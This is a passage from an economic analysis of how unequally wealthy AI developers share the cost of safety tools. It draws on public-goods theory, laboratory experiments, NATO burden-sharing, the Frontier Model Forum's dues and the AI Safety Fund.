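The calculations so far assume that everyone's contributions add up. Varian takes two alternatives from the economist Jack Hirshleifer and explains all three cases with city walls. If builders all strengthen the same wall, their efforts add up. If each is responsible for one stretch, attackers will come over the lowest, so the city's safety depends on the worst contribution. If each builds a separate wall around the whole city, its safety depends on the highest wall.

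A library of safety tests is closest to the single wall because developers' contributions roughly add up. One developer may write tests for help with weapons and another for deception, and users can run both. Duplicate tests add little, so the total is not an exact sum, but the predictions from wealth, preference and productivity apply most directly to this kind of tool.

### When only the best tool counts

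The benefit from automated auditing tools depends mostly on the best one available, because a developer that already has an excellent tool gains little from adding a weaker one.

Suppose that such a tool costs 2 to build, and is worth 10 to one developer and 3 to another. If the first developer builds it, the first gains 8 and the second gains 3. If the second builds it, the first gains 10 and the second gains 1. In either case, the builder would do worse by stopping, since neither developer would then have the tool, and the other would do worse by building a duplicate. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and either developer may end up paying, regardless of which is richer or has more at stake.

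In another equilibrium, both developers leave the decision to chance and, oddly, the one with more to gain builds less often. Each must build just often enough to make the other indifferent between building and waiting. The second developer gets 1 for certain by building, so it is indifferent when the first builds a third of the time. The first gets 8 by building, so the second must build 80% of the time. As a result, neither builds 13% of the time.

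People don't seem to behave that way. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports a laboratory game in which one player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. When all victims faced the same cost of 25, each paid 47% of the time in groups of two victims and 24% in groups of five. When one victim faced a cost of 25 and the rest 35, the low-cost victim paid 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, and the others hardly ever paid. Players in the larger groups took some rounds to settle into this pattern.

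So a modest difference can be enough to determine who pays, provided that everyone can see it. The players in this game had different costs, and they knew this from the instructions. AI developers seldom know what a tool would cost a rival, but they know roughly who is rich. Wealth might therefore determine who pays because it is the most visible difference, even where it isn't the most important.

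Timing can also decide who pays. In Varian's model, the party that moves first chooses the outcome it prefers, so a developer that visibly assigns its testing team to other work may leave somebody else to pay for the tool.

The fixed-price example makes wealth look less important than it often is, because the poorer developer's tool is just as good as the richer one's would be. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, let the builder choose how much to spend. In their example, two players have the same tastes, and each would spend half its income if it had to provide the good alone. Either may end up paying if neither has more than twice the other's income. Above that ratio, the richer player always pays, because the poorer one would provide too little to satisfy it.

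Shared tools take far less than half of a developer's budget. With a = 0.02, the same calculation raises the limit from 2 to about 2.7, which changes the four-developer example. When contributions added up, the developer with 40 could rely on the richest to top up a tool that was too small. If only the best tool counts, the richest would have to build a complete tool of its own for 1.96, and the improvement isn't worth that much to it, so the developer with 40 could end up paying for everyone. If the developer with 10 built the tool instead, the richest would find it too poor and build a better one.

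Real auditing tools fall between the single wall and the separate walls, because outsiders can add scenarios to an existing tool. Cornes and Hartley show that, for the preferences they study, the result still holds if a second contribution adds only a little. The same parties can end up paying as when it adds nothing.

### When one accident harms everyone

The AI industry's reputation may depend on its least careful developer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, as accidents have done in nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought a public and regulatory backlash against every American nuclear operator. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong.

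In the pure version of this case, the good is only as large as the smallest contribution. Nobody gains by giving more than the least generous member, so everyone gives the same amount. Cornes and Hartley show that this amount can be anything from zero up to the level the least willing member would choose. In the four-developer example, where one unit is $10 million, that upper limit is about $196,000. Giving that much costs the poorest developer 2% of its wealth and the richest 0.02%, the reverse of what Olson predicted.

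The richest developer in the example has a strong reason to change this. At that level, it would gain about $100 if every developer spent another dollar on safety. This would cost it $2, one for its own increase and one to cover the poorest developer's, since the other two would willingly match the increase. The exact gain depends on the formula, but the general reason for it is that the richest developer's own extra spending achieves nothing until the weakest member improves.

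Cash would be a poor way to help, because the smallest developer in the example would put only about two cents of each extra dollar into safety and spend the rest on itself. A finished tool, with help in running it, is harder to divert to other uses. This may be the best argument for expecting large developers to give safety tools away even if they aren't generous, but it holds only if the small developer runs the tool and acts on the results.

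Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people free-ride less in this situation. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding when the lowest contribution determined the result and the most when the highest did. Their players moved in sequence, however, so the first player could set a high level and expect the second to match it. Varian shows that moving in sequence leads to the best of the possible equilibria. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported the assumption that players will settle on the best equilibrium by themselves.

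In Varian's model, a system whose reliability depends on whichever member makes the least effort becomes less reliable as members join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. A richer leading developer would not offset this unless it spent some of its money on the other developers.

A careless developer bears only part of the damage from an accident, which weakens the accident argument. Trout expects this to create a strong incentive to cut corners, so shared reputation, which gives a large developer a reason to help others, also gives every developer a reason to skimp on safety. The least careful developer may also be one of the richest, in which case free tools from its rivals will probably make little difference.

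Developers' reputations are also only partly shared. Trout thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, so customers may leave a rival's clumsy chatbot for a better one. The argument that reputation is shared is stronger for rare disasters, which could turn the public and regulators against all developers.

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators concluded that they were "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and grades operators. Its influence comes largely from peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer also requires operators to be members, and federal regulators can revoke a licence. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a similar role for insurance in AI. The nuclear case suggests that companies will organise to raise the standards of their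 weakest members, though the nuclear operators did so only after an accident, and they combined help with inspection.

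## What people and states do when their means are unequal

Economists test theories of public goods by giving people money and letting them choose how much to contribute. When some players get more than others, the richer ones usually give more money but a smaller share of what they have. The poorest give a good deal, although the wealth-only model often predicts they will give nothing. NATO members' military spending once fitted that model better than the laboratory results do, but later figures fit it less well.

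### One round of the game

*Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods* (Buckley and Croson, 2006) uses a common form of the experiment. In each round, two members of a four-person group receive 25 tokens each and the other two receive 50 each. Players earn 1 cent for every token they keep. Each token put in the group account earns half a cent for all four members, including the contributor.

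| What the players do | A 50-token player earns | A 25-token player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| Everyone gives 10 tokens | 60 cents | 35 cents |
| One 50-token player gives nothing, the rest give 10 | 65 cents for that player, 55 for the other | 30 cents |
| Everyone gives everything | 75 cents | 75 cents |

A player who holds back 10 tokens keeps 10 cents and loses only 5 cents from the group account, whatever the others do. Someone who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, even though all four players would earn more if everyone gave everything.

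In a linear game like this one, theory predicts that nobody pays, not even the richest player. A kept token is worth 1 cent to its owner however many tokens they have, so giving is no easier for a rich player than for a poor one, unlike in the wealth-only model. Linear games are therefore better for measuring what people feel they owe one another than for testing whether wealth decides who pays. Testing the role of wealth requires a game in which even a selfish player wants to buy some of the shared good.

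### A direct test of the model

In *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*, Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996) tested whether groups supply more of a public good as incomes become more unequal, as Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model predicts. Group totals fitted the model, but players with low incomes gave more than predicted and players with high incomes gave less.

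*Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) lists how unequal these groups were, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. It ranged from 0.067 to 0.367. In a group of three with two equally poor members, 0.367 would mean that the richest had 70% of the money. Chan, Mestelman and Muller (2008) describe the same pattern in three-person groups. Total contributions fitted Warr's neutrality result when money moved between contributors, but the richer players gave less than the model predicted and the poorer ones gave more.

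Some of this behavior may be less generous, or less selfish, than it looks. A player whose predicted contribution is zero can't give less than that, so any mistake looks like generosity. And when poor players give more than predicted, a rich player's best reply in the model is to give less. In the earlier example with wealth of 1, 2 and 3, the predicted contributions are 0, 0.33 and 1.33. If the two poorer players gave 0.2 and 0.5 instead, the richest player's best reply would fall to 1.15.

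But the total would then be 1.85, well above the predicted 1.67. Since the real totals fitted the model, the rich players probably cut back by more than self-interest required. In *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Chan, Godby and colleagues suggest that this happens because people feel distress when they give a larger or smaller share of their income than others do on average. In the three-player example, the model predicts shares of 0%, 17% and 44%. A wish to be closer to the average would raise the lowest share and reduce the highest.

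### Equal amounts or equal shares?

Players who want to be fair still have to decide what fairness means. In Buckley and Croson's experiment, nine groups played ten rounds each, with the same anonymous partners throughout. Rich and poor players gave about the same number of tokens. The poor gave slightly more, but that difference could easily have been chance. As a share of income, the poor gave about 11 percentage points more than the rich.

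Buckley and Croson think that players saw a quarter of the group's total as their fair share, whatever their income. Players who gave less than a quarter in one round tended to give more in the next, and those who gave more than a quarter tended to cut back. On average, they closed a little over half the gap. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually large gift will often be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody is thinking about fairness. The experimenters also told players the group's average gift in tokens after every round, which may have made equal amounts seem like the natural standard.

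Suchon and Théroude reached a somewhat different conclusion from much more evidence. They pooled individual decisions from 24 published experiments with linear games, covering 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. Poor players gave 55% of their endowments on average and rich players 43%, while players in groups with equal endowments gave 58%. So inequality seems to reduce giving mainly among the rich.

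The gap between the shares of their endowments that the poor and the rich give also widens with inequality. Suchon and Théroude estimate it at 3.5 percentage points when the Gini coefficient is about 0.06 and at 20 points when it is about 0.45. The rich still pay more money. In a group of four where two members have three times as much as the other two, the Gini coefficient is 0.25, and by these estimates the rich give 41% of their endowments and the poor 53%. The rich hold 75% of the money and pay about 70% of the total. If cost is measured against endowment, that is slightly less than their proportionate share, so Olson's claim narrowly fails.

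Suchon and Théroude explain the gap with a simple formula. Players want money, but they also dislike giving a different share from the one they expect of others. A player gives

expected share − (cost per token × endowment) / 2c

where c is how strongly the player dislikes being out of line. In Buckley and Croson's game, the cost per token is half a cent. If c is 50 and everyone expects an average of 60%, a player with 25 tokens gives 47.5% and a player with 50 tokens gives 35%. Keeping to the norm costs the richer player more money, so the richer player departs further from it.

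The formula implies that more inequality should widen the gap from the first round, but in the pooled data it widens the gap only in later rounds. Players must therefore also be responding to something they see in the others' play. Perhaps each side thinks the other is doing less than it should, because they see that the poor give fewer tokens and the rich give a smaller share of what they have.

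Total giving falls with inequality in these games, from 59% of endowments in equal groups to 46% in unequal ones. Xu (2023), in *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, also concludes from a wide range of experiments that inequality discourages cooperation. More unequal groups supplied more in Chan and colleagues' game, but there a rich player had a selfish reason to contribute, which grew with the player's wealth. Developers are probably more like Chan and colleagues' players, since each needs safety tests for its own models.

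The pattern changes again when only the largest contribution counts, as with the auditing tools in the previous section. Suchon and Théroude summarise two experiments of this type, in which the rich gave more than the poor and inequality helped groups to coordinate. In one, the rich also gave a larger share of their endowments. Most of the rich players seem to have agreed that they should be the ones to pay. These experiments are the best laboratory support for the idea that a leading developer will build the main tool.

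### When the richer player is also more productive

The experiments described so far gave everyone the same productivity. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) varied productivity as well as wealth, in an online game played by 203 anonymous pairs. Each pair received 100 tokens per round, split either 50/50 or 75/25. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity and divided the result equally between the two. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 50% chance of being the last.

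The table covers the three treatments in which one player had 75 tokens and the other 25. The payoffs follow from the rules.

| Richer player's skill | Multipliers (richer, poorer) | Richer player's payoff if both give everything | If neither gives | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as partner's | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 75 | Giving was lower than in equal pairs and fell over time |
| Higher | 1.9, 1.3 | 87.5 | 75 | Giving stayed high |
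| Lower | 1.3, 1.9 | 72.5 | 75 | Cooperation broke down |

The result in the last row follows largely from the payoffs. A rich, unproductive player earns less when both players give everything than when neither gives anything, so the poorer player has nothing to offer in return for full cooperation. The poorer player, who starts from a payoff of only 25, gains a lot from full cooperation in every row.

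Hauser and colleagues found that, of the five treatments, pairs whose richer member was more productive created the most extra wealth. This was partly because the design let them create up to 75 extra tokens per round, compared with 45 for mismatched pairs, in which the poorer member was more productive. But the players also behaved differently. When the richer player was more productive, most rich players gave the same share of their tokens as their partner did, which meant giving three times as many. In mismatched pairs, rich players often gave only the same number of tokens as their partner. In 12% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer one also gave 25.

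Fairness appears to depend partly on what a contribution achieves. A rich developer with an excellent testing team may accept that it should do most of the work, because its effort achieves a lot. A rich developer with only a few inexperienced testers could more easily persuade itself that matching a start-up's contribution is enough.

Computer simulations give mixed results on how inequality affects cooperation. In Hauser and colleagues' simulations, cooperation failed when one player held nearly everything, but moderate inequality helped when the richer player was more productive. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Flores, Vainstein and colleagues, 2023) simulated players on a grid who copied more successful neighbours. Large contributors sometimes harmed small ones, but whether this reduced cooperation depended on the grid's layout. *Simulating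 Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used language models as players. The models usually reproduced the direction of effects seen in people, but often exaggerated their size. These simulations can suggest what to test, but they aren't evidence of what people do.

### Paying towards a fixed target

Some shared goods are worthless unless contributions reach a certain level. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2017) studied this case with 320 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Players in groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120 for a climate project. They kept whatever they hadn't given if the group reached the target, but had a 90% chance of losing it all if the group fell short. In the unequal groups, players started with €20, €30, €40,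 €40, €50 and €60, and everyone could see what each player had given.

Every group reached the target. The poorest players gave 71.4% of their endowments, or about €14, and the richest gave 46.6%, or about €28. Since the target was half of the group's money, Vicens and colleagues treat 50% as a fair share for each player. By that measure, the richest fell slightly short and, more strikingly, the poorest gave far more than their share. Players could give at most €4 per round, so the richest could contribute no more than two thirds of their money, while the poorest could contribute all of it.

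Players who give nothing in this game may lose nearly everything, so paying can be in their own interest. Many divisions of the €120 are Nash equilibria, including some in which the poor pay most, so theory alone can't determine who should pay. The rich had three times as much to lose as the poorest, so it is a little surprising that they didn't pay a larger share.

About two thirds of all players agreed that those with more capital should contribute proportionally more. But among the richest players, who started with €60, those who firmly agreed gave €2.60 per round, while the others gave €3.05. Only about 27 people started with €60, so the difference may mean little. Still, it suggests that a rich developer's public support for proportional payments would be weak evidence that it intends to pay them.

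Groups in other experiments reached such targets less often. Vicens and colleagues describe an earlier version with equal endowments and the same risk, in which only half of the groups succeeded. In another experiment, inequality made success less likely, but letting players announce their intentions made it more likely again. Sharing intentions may therefore help unequal groups more than a large combined budget does.

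### What NATO members spent

The classic field test of the exploitation hypothesis uses countries instead of individuals. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of national income that each spent on its military in 1964. The two rankings had a statistically significant positive correlation, so larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on the military. This goes further than most of the laboratory results, in which the rich gave more money but a smaller share of what they had.

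"Rich" here means having a large economy, not a high income per person. For a developer, the equivalent is total resources, so a company of twelve very well-paid researchers would count as poor. Comparing ranks also doesn't show how much heavier the large countries' burdens were, or whether the size of their economies was the cause. The largest ally, the United States, had military interests all over the world and might have spent heavily without the alliance. Portugal, with its colonial commitments, was an exception to the pattern.

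Later figures fit the hypothesis less well. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Greece spent 3.6% of its national product on its military in 2000 and Turkey 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for Britain and 1.5% for Germany. The usual explanation is that Greece and Turkey were arming partly against each other. Studies of burden-sharing now often treat such national protection as a private co-benefit of military spending.

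Contributions are also hard to measure. A Greek tank stationed to deter Turkey counts in full as part of Greece's burden, but it may add very little to the security of Denmark or Canada. Similarly, a developer's spending on safety tests may count in full as its contribution even if the tests do little for other developers.

The ranking also changes with the type of contribution. In 2000, Denmark spent a larger share of its national product on peacekeeping than any other ally, although its economy ranked 13th of 18. A different ally led when whole military budgets were counted. Danish soldiers were apparently no better trained for peacekeeping than other allies' soldiers, so Denmark's higher spending seems more likely to reflect a stronger preference for peacekeeping than greater skill at it.

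### What carries over to AI developers

The first difference is that wealth is more unequal among the four invented developers, who have 100, 40, 10 and 1, than in the experiments. Buckley and Croson's rich players had twice as much as the poor ones, and the largest ratio in the experiments by Hauser and colleagues and by Vicens and colleagues was three to one. The highest Gini coefficient in Suchon and Théroude's data is 0.51, compared with 0.54 for the four developers. With gaps that large, equal amounts can't be the norm for any serious project, since a developer with $10 million can't match a $20 million gift. Developers could give equal shares of their wealth, but the pooled data suggest that the rich fall further below equal shares as inequality grows.

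Anonymity probably matters most for the finding that the rich give a smaller share. Buckley and Croson's players never learned who gave what, so a rich player could give little without embarrassment. Sreedhar and colleagues cite other experiments in which people gave more when they had to announce their contributions. Since developers can put their names on their tools, the laboratory results may understate what a rich developer gives to a visible project. They are a better guide to less visible work, such as fixing faults in others' software. But visibility alone doesn't remove the gap, because Vicens and colleagues' players could see every contribution and the rich still gave a smaller share.

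Cooperation should be easier among a few developers that expect to keep dealing with one another. In Buckley and Croson's game, players knew the tenth round was the last, and contributions fell steadily. In Hauser and colleagues' game, players didn't know when play would end, and contributions stayed fairly stable in four of the five treatments, falling only when players differed in wealth but not in skill. Developers have no agreed last round either, but they may disagree about what each owes. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes experiments in which unequal pairs started with mismatched expectations and took longer to settle on the best joint outcome.

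The climate groups' success depended on a fixed target and a severe penalty for missing it. An open-ended test library has neither, and because it can always be a little better or worse, no single contribution is obviously decisive. A joint project with a set budget that will go ahead only if enough developers sign up is closer to the climate game, and a small developer may well pay more than its proportionate share of such a project.

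Small stakes are the hardest limitation to get around. In Suchon and Théroude's data, the average endowment for one decision was worth about $6 in 1998 prices. At that level, a person can afford to be fair just to feel fair. In their formula, doubling everyone's endowment doubles how far each player falls below the expected share, unless the dislike of deviating from that share grows too. The formula surely overstates the effect at very high stakes, since it implies that nobody would give anything when millions of dollars are involved, but it is a reason to expect norms of fairness to affect a developer's choices less than a student's.

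Developers also answer to shareholders, who may ask why the company is paying for software that its rivals use. A manager who believes in fair shares would need to give shareholders a business reason, such as a better product or a safer industry. Staff may have more freedom with their own time, so a sense of fairness might lead more easily to a code contribution than to a large payment.

NATO is probably a better comparison than laboratory experiments in these respects. It has few members, they deal with one another for decades and can see one another's budgets, and their governments have to justify large sums to voters. But allies don't compete for the same customers, so they have less reason than developers to mind when a free rider gets stronger. NATO's record suggests looking first at what each developer needs for itself, since Greece and Turkey spent heavily for reasons that had little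 to do with the size of their economies.

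## Pooled money: dues, funds and joint bodies

Cash is the easiest contribution to compare because a dollar buys the same amount whichever company gives it. The best-documented pool is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members exchange information about threats. Judging by its accounts, every member appears to pay the same dues, about $500,000 a year, although the largest member had several hundred times the revenue of the smallest. Under the wealth-only model, the largest member would have paid the full cost.

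### Who belongs to the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the board because, according to the Forum's first tax filing (republished by the website Siviq), the Forum has only one class of voting member and each voting member appoints one director. Amazon therefore has the same formal say as Anthropic in how the Forum spends its money.

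To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can qualify without having the best model. The Forum chose this fairly loose definition so that more organisations could contribute, but very few developers can meet it.

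The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* adds other conditions. An applicant must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks and show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. So the members were already spending money on safety before they paid any dues. Because poor developers can't join, the Forum's accounts can show how rich developers share costs, but not whether poor ones would pay.

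Members also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. In the standard model, any party can cut its contribution to zero as soon as it expects the others to pay. A three-year commitment makes that harder and probably helps the Forum hire staff.

### What the members seem to pay

The Forum says in one sentence that its funding comes from members' fees. It gives no amounts, so the only way to estimate the dues is to work backwards from the totals.

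Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's tax filing for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, shows $2 million in membership dues and $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of the year. Its annual report shows revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025.

Equal dues of $500,000 per member fit all of these figures. Four members would pay $2 million, six would pay $3 million, and the debt would be one member's unpaid dues.

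A scale that charged the technology giants more than the start-ups would not fit the Forum's income. Suppose that giants pay H and start-ups pay L. The Forum had two of each in the first year, so 2H + 2L = $2 million. It had four giants and two start-ups the next year, so 4H + 2L = $3 million. Subtracting gives 2H = $1 million, so H and L are both $500,000. Dues in proportion to revenue would fit even worse, because the Forum's income would have more than doubled when Amazon and Meta joined, and it rose by only half.

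This calculation assumes that the fee scale stayed the same, that dues were nearly all of the Forum's income, and that Amazon and Meta paid nothing until fiscal 2025. The last assumption is the weakest, because both companies joined about six weeks before the first year ended. The missing $500,000 may have been a newcomer's first dues payment. In that case the founders paid $1.5 million in total, or $375,000 each if they paid equally, and the next year's total should have been $2.5 million.

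The tax filing and the annual report also seem to use different labels for the same year, fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 respectively. If these are two different years, six members may have paid the same total as four had paid before, and the case for equal dues would be much weaker.

A later tax filing could show whether dues reached $3 million, but not who paid them, because the form reports membership dues as a single total. It is a good inference that members pay equal dues, but no document has confirmed it so far.

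In its first year the Forum spent $1.03 million, about half of what members had paid or owed. It spent about $400,000 on pay and $202,000, a fifth of the total, on lawyers, and made no grants. The legal spending would fit Felstead's concern about competitors who cooperate, although any new organisation needs lawyers. The Forum's working groups, published guidance and information exchange depend mainly on staff, so members' dues probably pay for very little test software directly.

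### Four rich companies and two poorer ones

The table compares equal dues with each member's revenue in 2024, a year that overlaps with the Forum's fiscal 2025. The revenue figures for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta come from their financial reports, and OpenAI's figure of about $3.7 billion comes from press reports. For Anthropic, the table uses the annual rate of about $1 billion that the company gave for the start of 2025, which is higher than its actual 2024 revenue. The last two columns divide the same $3 million in other ways, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

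| Member | Revenue | Equal dues, per $1 million of revenue | Dues in proportion to revenue | Wealth-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $638 billion | $0.78 | $1,348,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Google | $350 billion | $1.43 | $740,000 | $0 |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $1.91 | $554,000 | $0 |
| Meta | $165 billion | $3.03 | $349,000 | $0 |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion | $135 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $500 | $2,000 | $0 |

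If dues are equal, OpenAI and Anthropic pay a third of the total but earn about 0.3% of the members' combined revenue. As a share of revenue, Anthropic's dues are more than 600 times Amazon's. Olson's claim that the rich bear a disproportionate share fails here by a wide margin, at least when endowment is measured by revenue.

In the wealth-only model, Amazon pays everything, because another company would contribute only if its revenue were within $3 million of Amazon's, and Amazon took in more than that every three minutes.

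Revenue is a crude measure of these companies' resources. Amazon's includes grocery sales and parcel delivery, and the two start-ups could spend investors' money as well as their own income. Some of that money came from richer members. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion to Anthropic. OpenAI might well have earned the most of the six from selling access to AI models.

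But the model does not fit this case under any plausible measure of wealth. In the model, two contributors give equal amounts only if they started with equal wealth, and these six did not.

The start-ups' dues have also since fallen as a share of revenue, because both companies have grown very quickly. If Anthropic's revenue became 50 times larger and its dues stayed the same, it would pay $10 per million dollars of revenue, still about 13 times Amazon's rate in the table.

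### The price of a seat

The wealth-only model was built for public goods, but a Forum membership is mostly a club good, because a company that doesn't pay gets no seat on the board and no place in the information exchange. The members set up the exchange in March 2025 with a formal agreement that covers weaknesses, attacks and signs of dangerous capabilities.

This changes the decision each company faces. In the standard model, a company decides how much to add to what others are giving. Here it probably decides only whether a seat is worth $500,000. A company such as Amazon or Anthropic can't rely on another company to pay for its seat.

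Equal dues can still be a bad idea if members value a seat very differently. Suppose the Forum needs $3 million and Anthropic thinks its seat is worth only $300,000. At equal dues of $500,000, Anthropic would leave and the other five members would have to pay $600,000 each. If they let Anthropic stay for $300,000, they would each pay only $540,000. If nobody has a discount, then either every member thinks a seat is worth at least $500,000 or the sums are too small to be worth negotiating.

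I suspect the size of the sums matters a lot, even for the start-ups.

Half a million dollars is roughly the cost of a few experienced AI engineers, and the legal costs of negotiating who should pay less could use up much of the saving.

The equal votes are another possible reason. With proportional dues, Amazon would pay 45% of the bill and might expect more than one vote in six. Smaller members may prefer to pay more than their proportionate share to keep an equal say.

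Equal dues also resemble the equal gifts in Buckley and Croson's experiment. Equal dues can work at the Forum because it charges very little and admits only companies that can easily afford to pay.

Besides paying dues, members contribute staff time to working groups, and the largest companies may well send more people. The Forum does not publish a count of those hours, so the true split of costs could be less equal than the split of dues.

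### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 and gives grants to independent researchers, has paid for shared safety tools more directly than any other pool. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives its size as "$10 million+", while the annual report gives $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and a little over $5.2 million to 11 more in its second, in November 2025. The remaining money is for narrower projects on urgent problems.

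One of the grants helped SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, build the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs, and measures whether a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the Forum was still reviewing for dangerous information before release. Both are shared safety tools, though neither is openly available for anyone to download.

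The Fund's supporters are the Forum's four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and one individual, Jaan Tallinn. The Forum has not published how much each gave, or how much the companies gave in total. The companies gave an average of about $3 million each if the other four supporters gave almost nothing, and $1.5 million each if all eight gave equally. They may also have given much less than that.

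So we can't tell from the Fund whether richer companies gave more, though the list of contributors is slightly more informative. It doesn't include Meta or Amazon, which is the richest member of the Forum and the only payer in the wealth-only model. Both companies joined the Forum after the Fund started, which may fully explain their absence. But they could have contributed later, and their safety teams can presumably use the virology test without contributing.

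Amazon and Meta may now be paying towards the Fund indirectly, through their Forum dues. The Meridian Institute (not the Meridian Labs that maintains Petri) ran the Fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over. If Forum staff manage the grants, all six members' dues help to cover that work. The annual report also mentions direct funding to grantees outside the Fund, but doesn't give an amount.

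### What other pools charge

Many industry associations charge larger companies more. FISD, an association for the financial data business, charges $2,356 a year to a company with revenue of up to $1 million and $49,599 to one with $150 million to $200 million. A company with $200 million in revenue therefore pays about 21 times as much as one with $1 million, although its revenue is 200 times as large. TM Forum, a telecoms association, also sets fees by annual revenue, according to its *How to join*.

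CIAB, an American insurance brokers' association, explains its dues formula in its *2023 Council Dues Chart*. A broker with revenue below $10 million pays a flat $13,200. Above that, the broker pays a percentage of each further slice of revenue. The percentage falls as revenue rises, and the association calls the scale "regressive".

These two scales are similar. When revenue rises from $10 million to $100 million, dues rise 3.8 times at FISD and 3.0 times at the brokers' association. A simple rule that sets dues in proportion to the square root of revenue gives nearly the same result, with dues rising about 3.2 times.

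Under the square-root rule, Amazon would pay about $998,000 of the Forum's $3 million, Google $739,000, Microsoft $640,000, Meta $508,000, OpenAI $76,000 and Anthropic $40,000. Meta would pay almost exactly what it seems to pay now. The two start-ups would save about $884,000 in total, and the three largest companies would pay nearly all of the difference.

Associations with many small members have a practical reason to use a sliding scale, because a flat fee high enough to cover costs would drive the small ones away. The Forum has no small members, so it can charge equal dues. If it lowered its entry requirement, it would probably have to give them up.

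Stanford University prices membership by benefits rather than company size. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* offers companies three levels, at $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000 a year. The center shares its research and software with everyone, so a company that wants only those has no reason to pay. The higher fees buy access to students for recruitment, more time with professors, and the company's name on a scholar's post. This is a clear example of private co-benefits paying for a public good. A small company that badly needs to recruit might pay more than a much larger one.

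The closest precedent for a group of technology companies paying equal amounts is the response to Heartbleed, a serious flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that much of the web uses. The Linux Foundation set up a fund for neglected open-source projects, and 13 companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. IBM, with revenue of about $100 billion, made the same minimum pledge as Rackspace, with about $1.5 billion.

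Exclusion can't explain the equal pledges after Heartbleed, because anyone could use OpenSSL without paying, as millions of websites did. Publicity probably explains more. Being on the list of supporters made a company look responsible, and a $100,000 pledge made it look about as responsible as the others, whatever its size. Companies had relied on the software for years, but it took a near-disaster to get them to pay for it.

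So equal contributions seem common when a few large companies pool fairly small sums, and sliding scales seem common when an association wants many members of different sizes. Neither pattern matches the wealth-only model, in which most members would pay nothing. But these are only a handful of pools, and they don't include any that collapsed because nobody would pay, since those don't publish fee scales.

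### A standards body for frontier AI

The next joint body may need much more money than the Forum. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an organisation to review the most advanced models before release. The industry would pay for it and the American government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

The companies have since gone ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The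 earlier plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account in Chinese by 李, lists the planned work: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting accidents, spelling out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the US Commerce Department's existing testing because they thought the government's resources might be too small.

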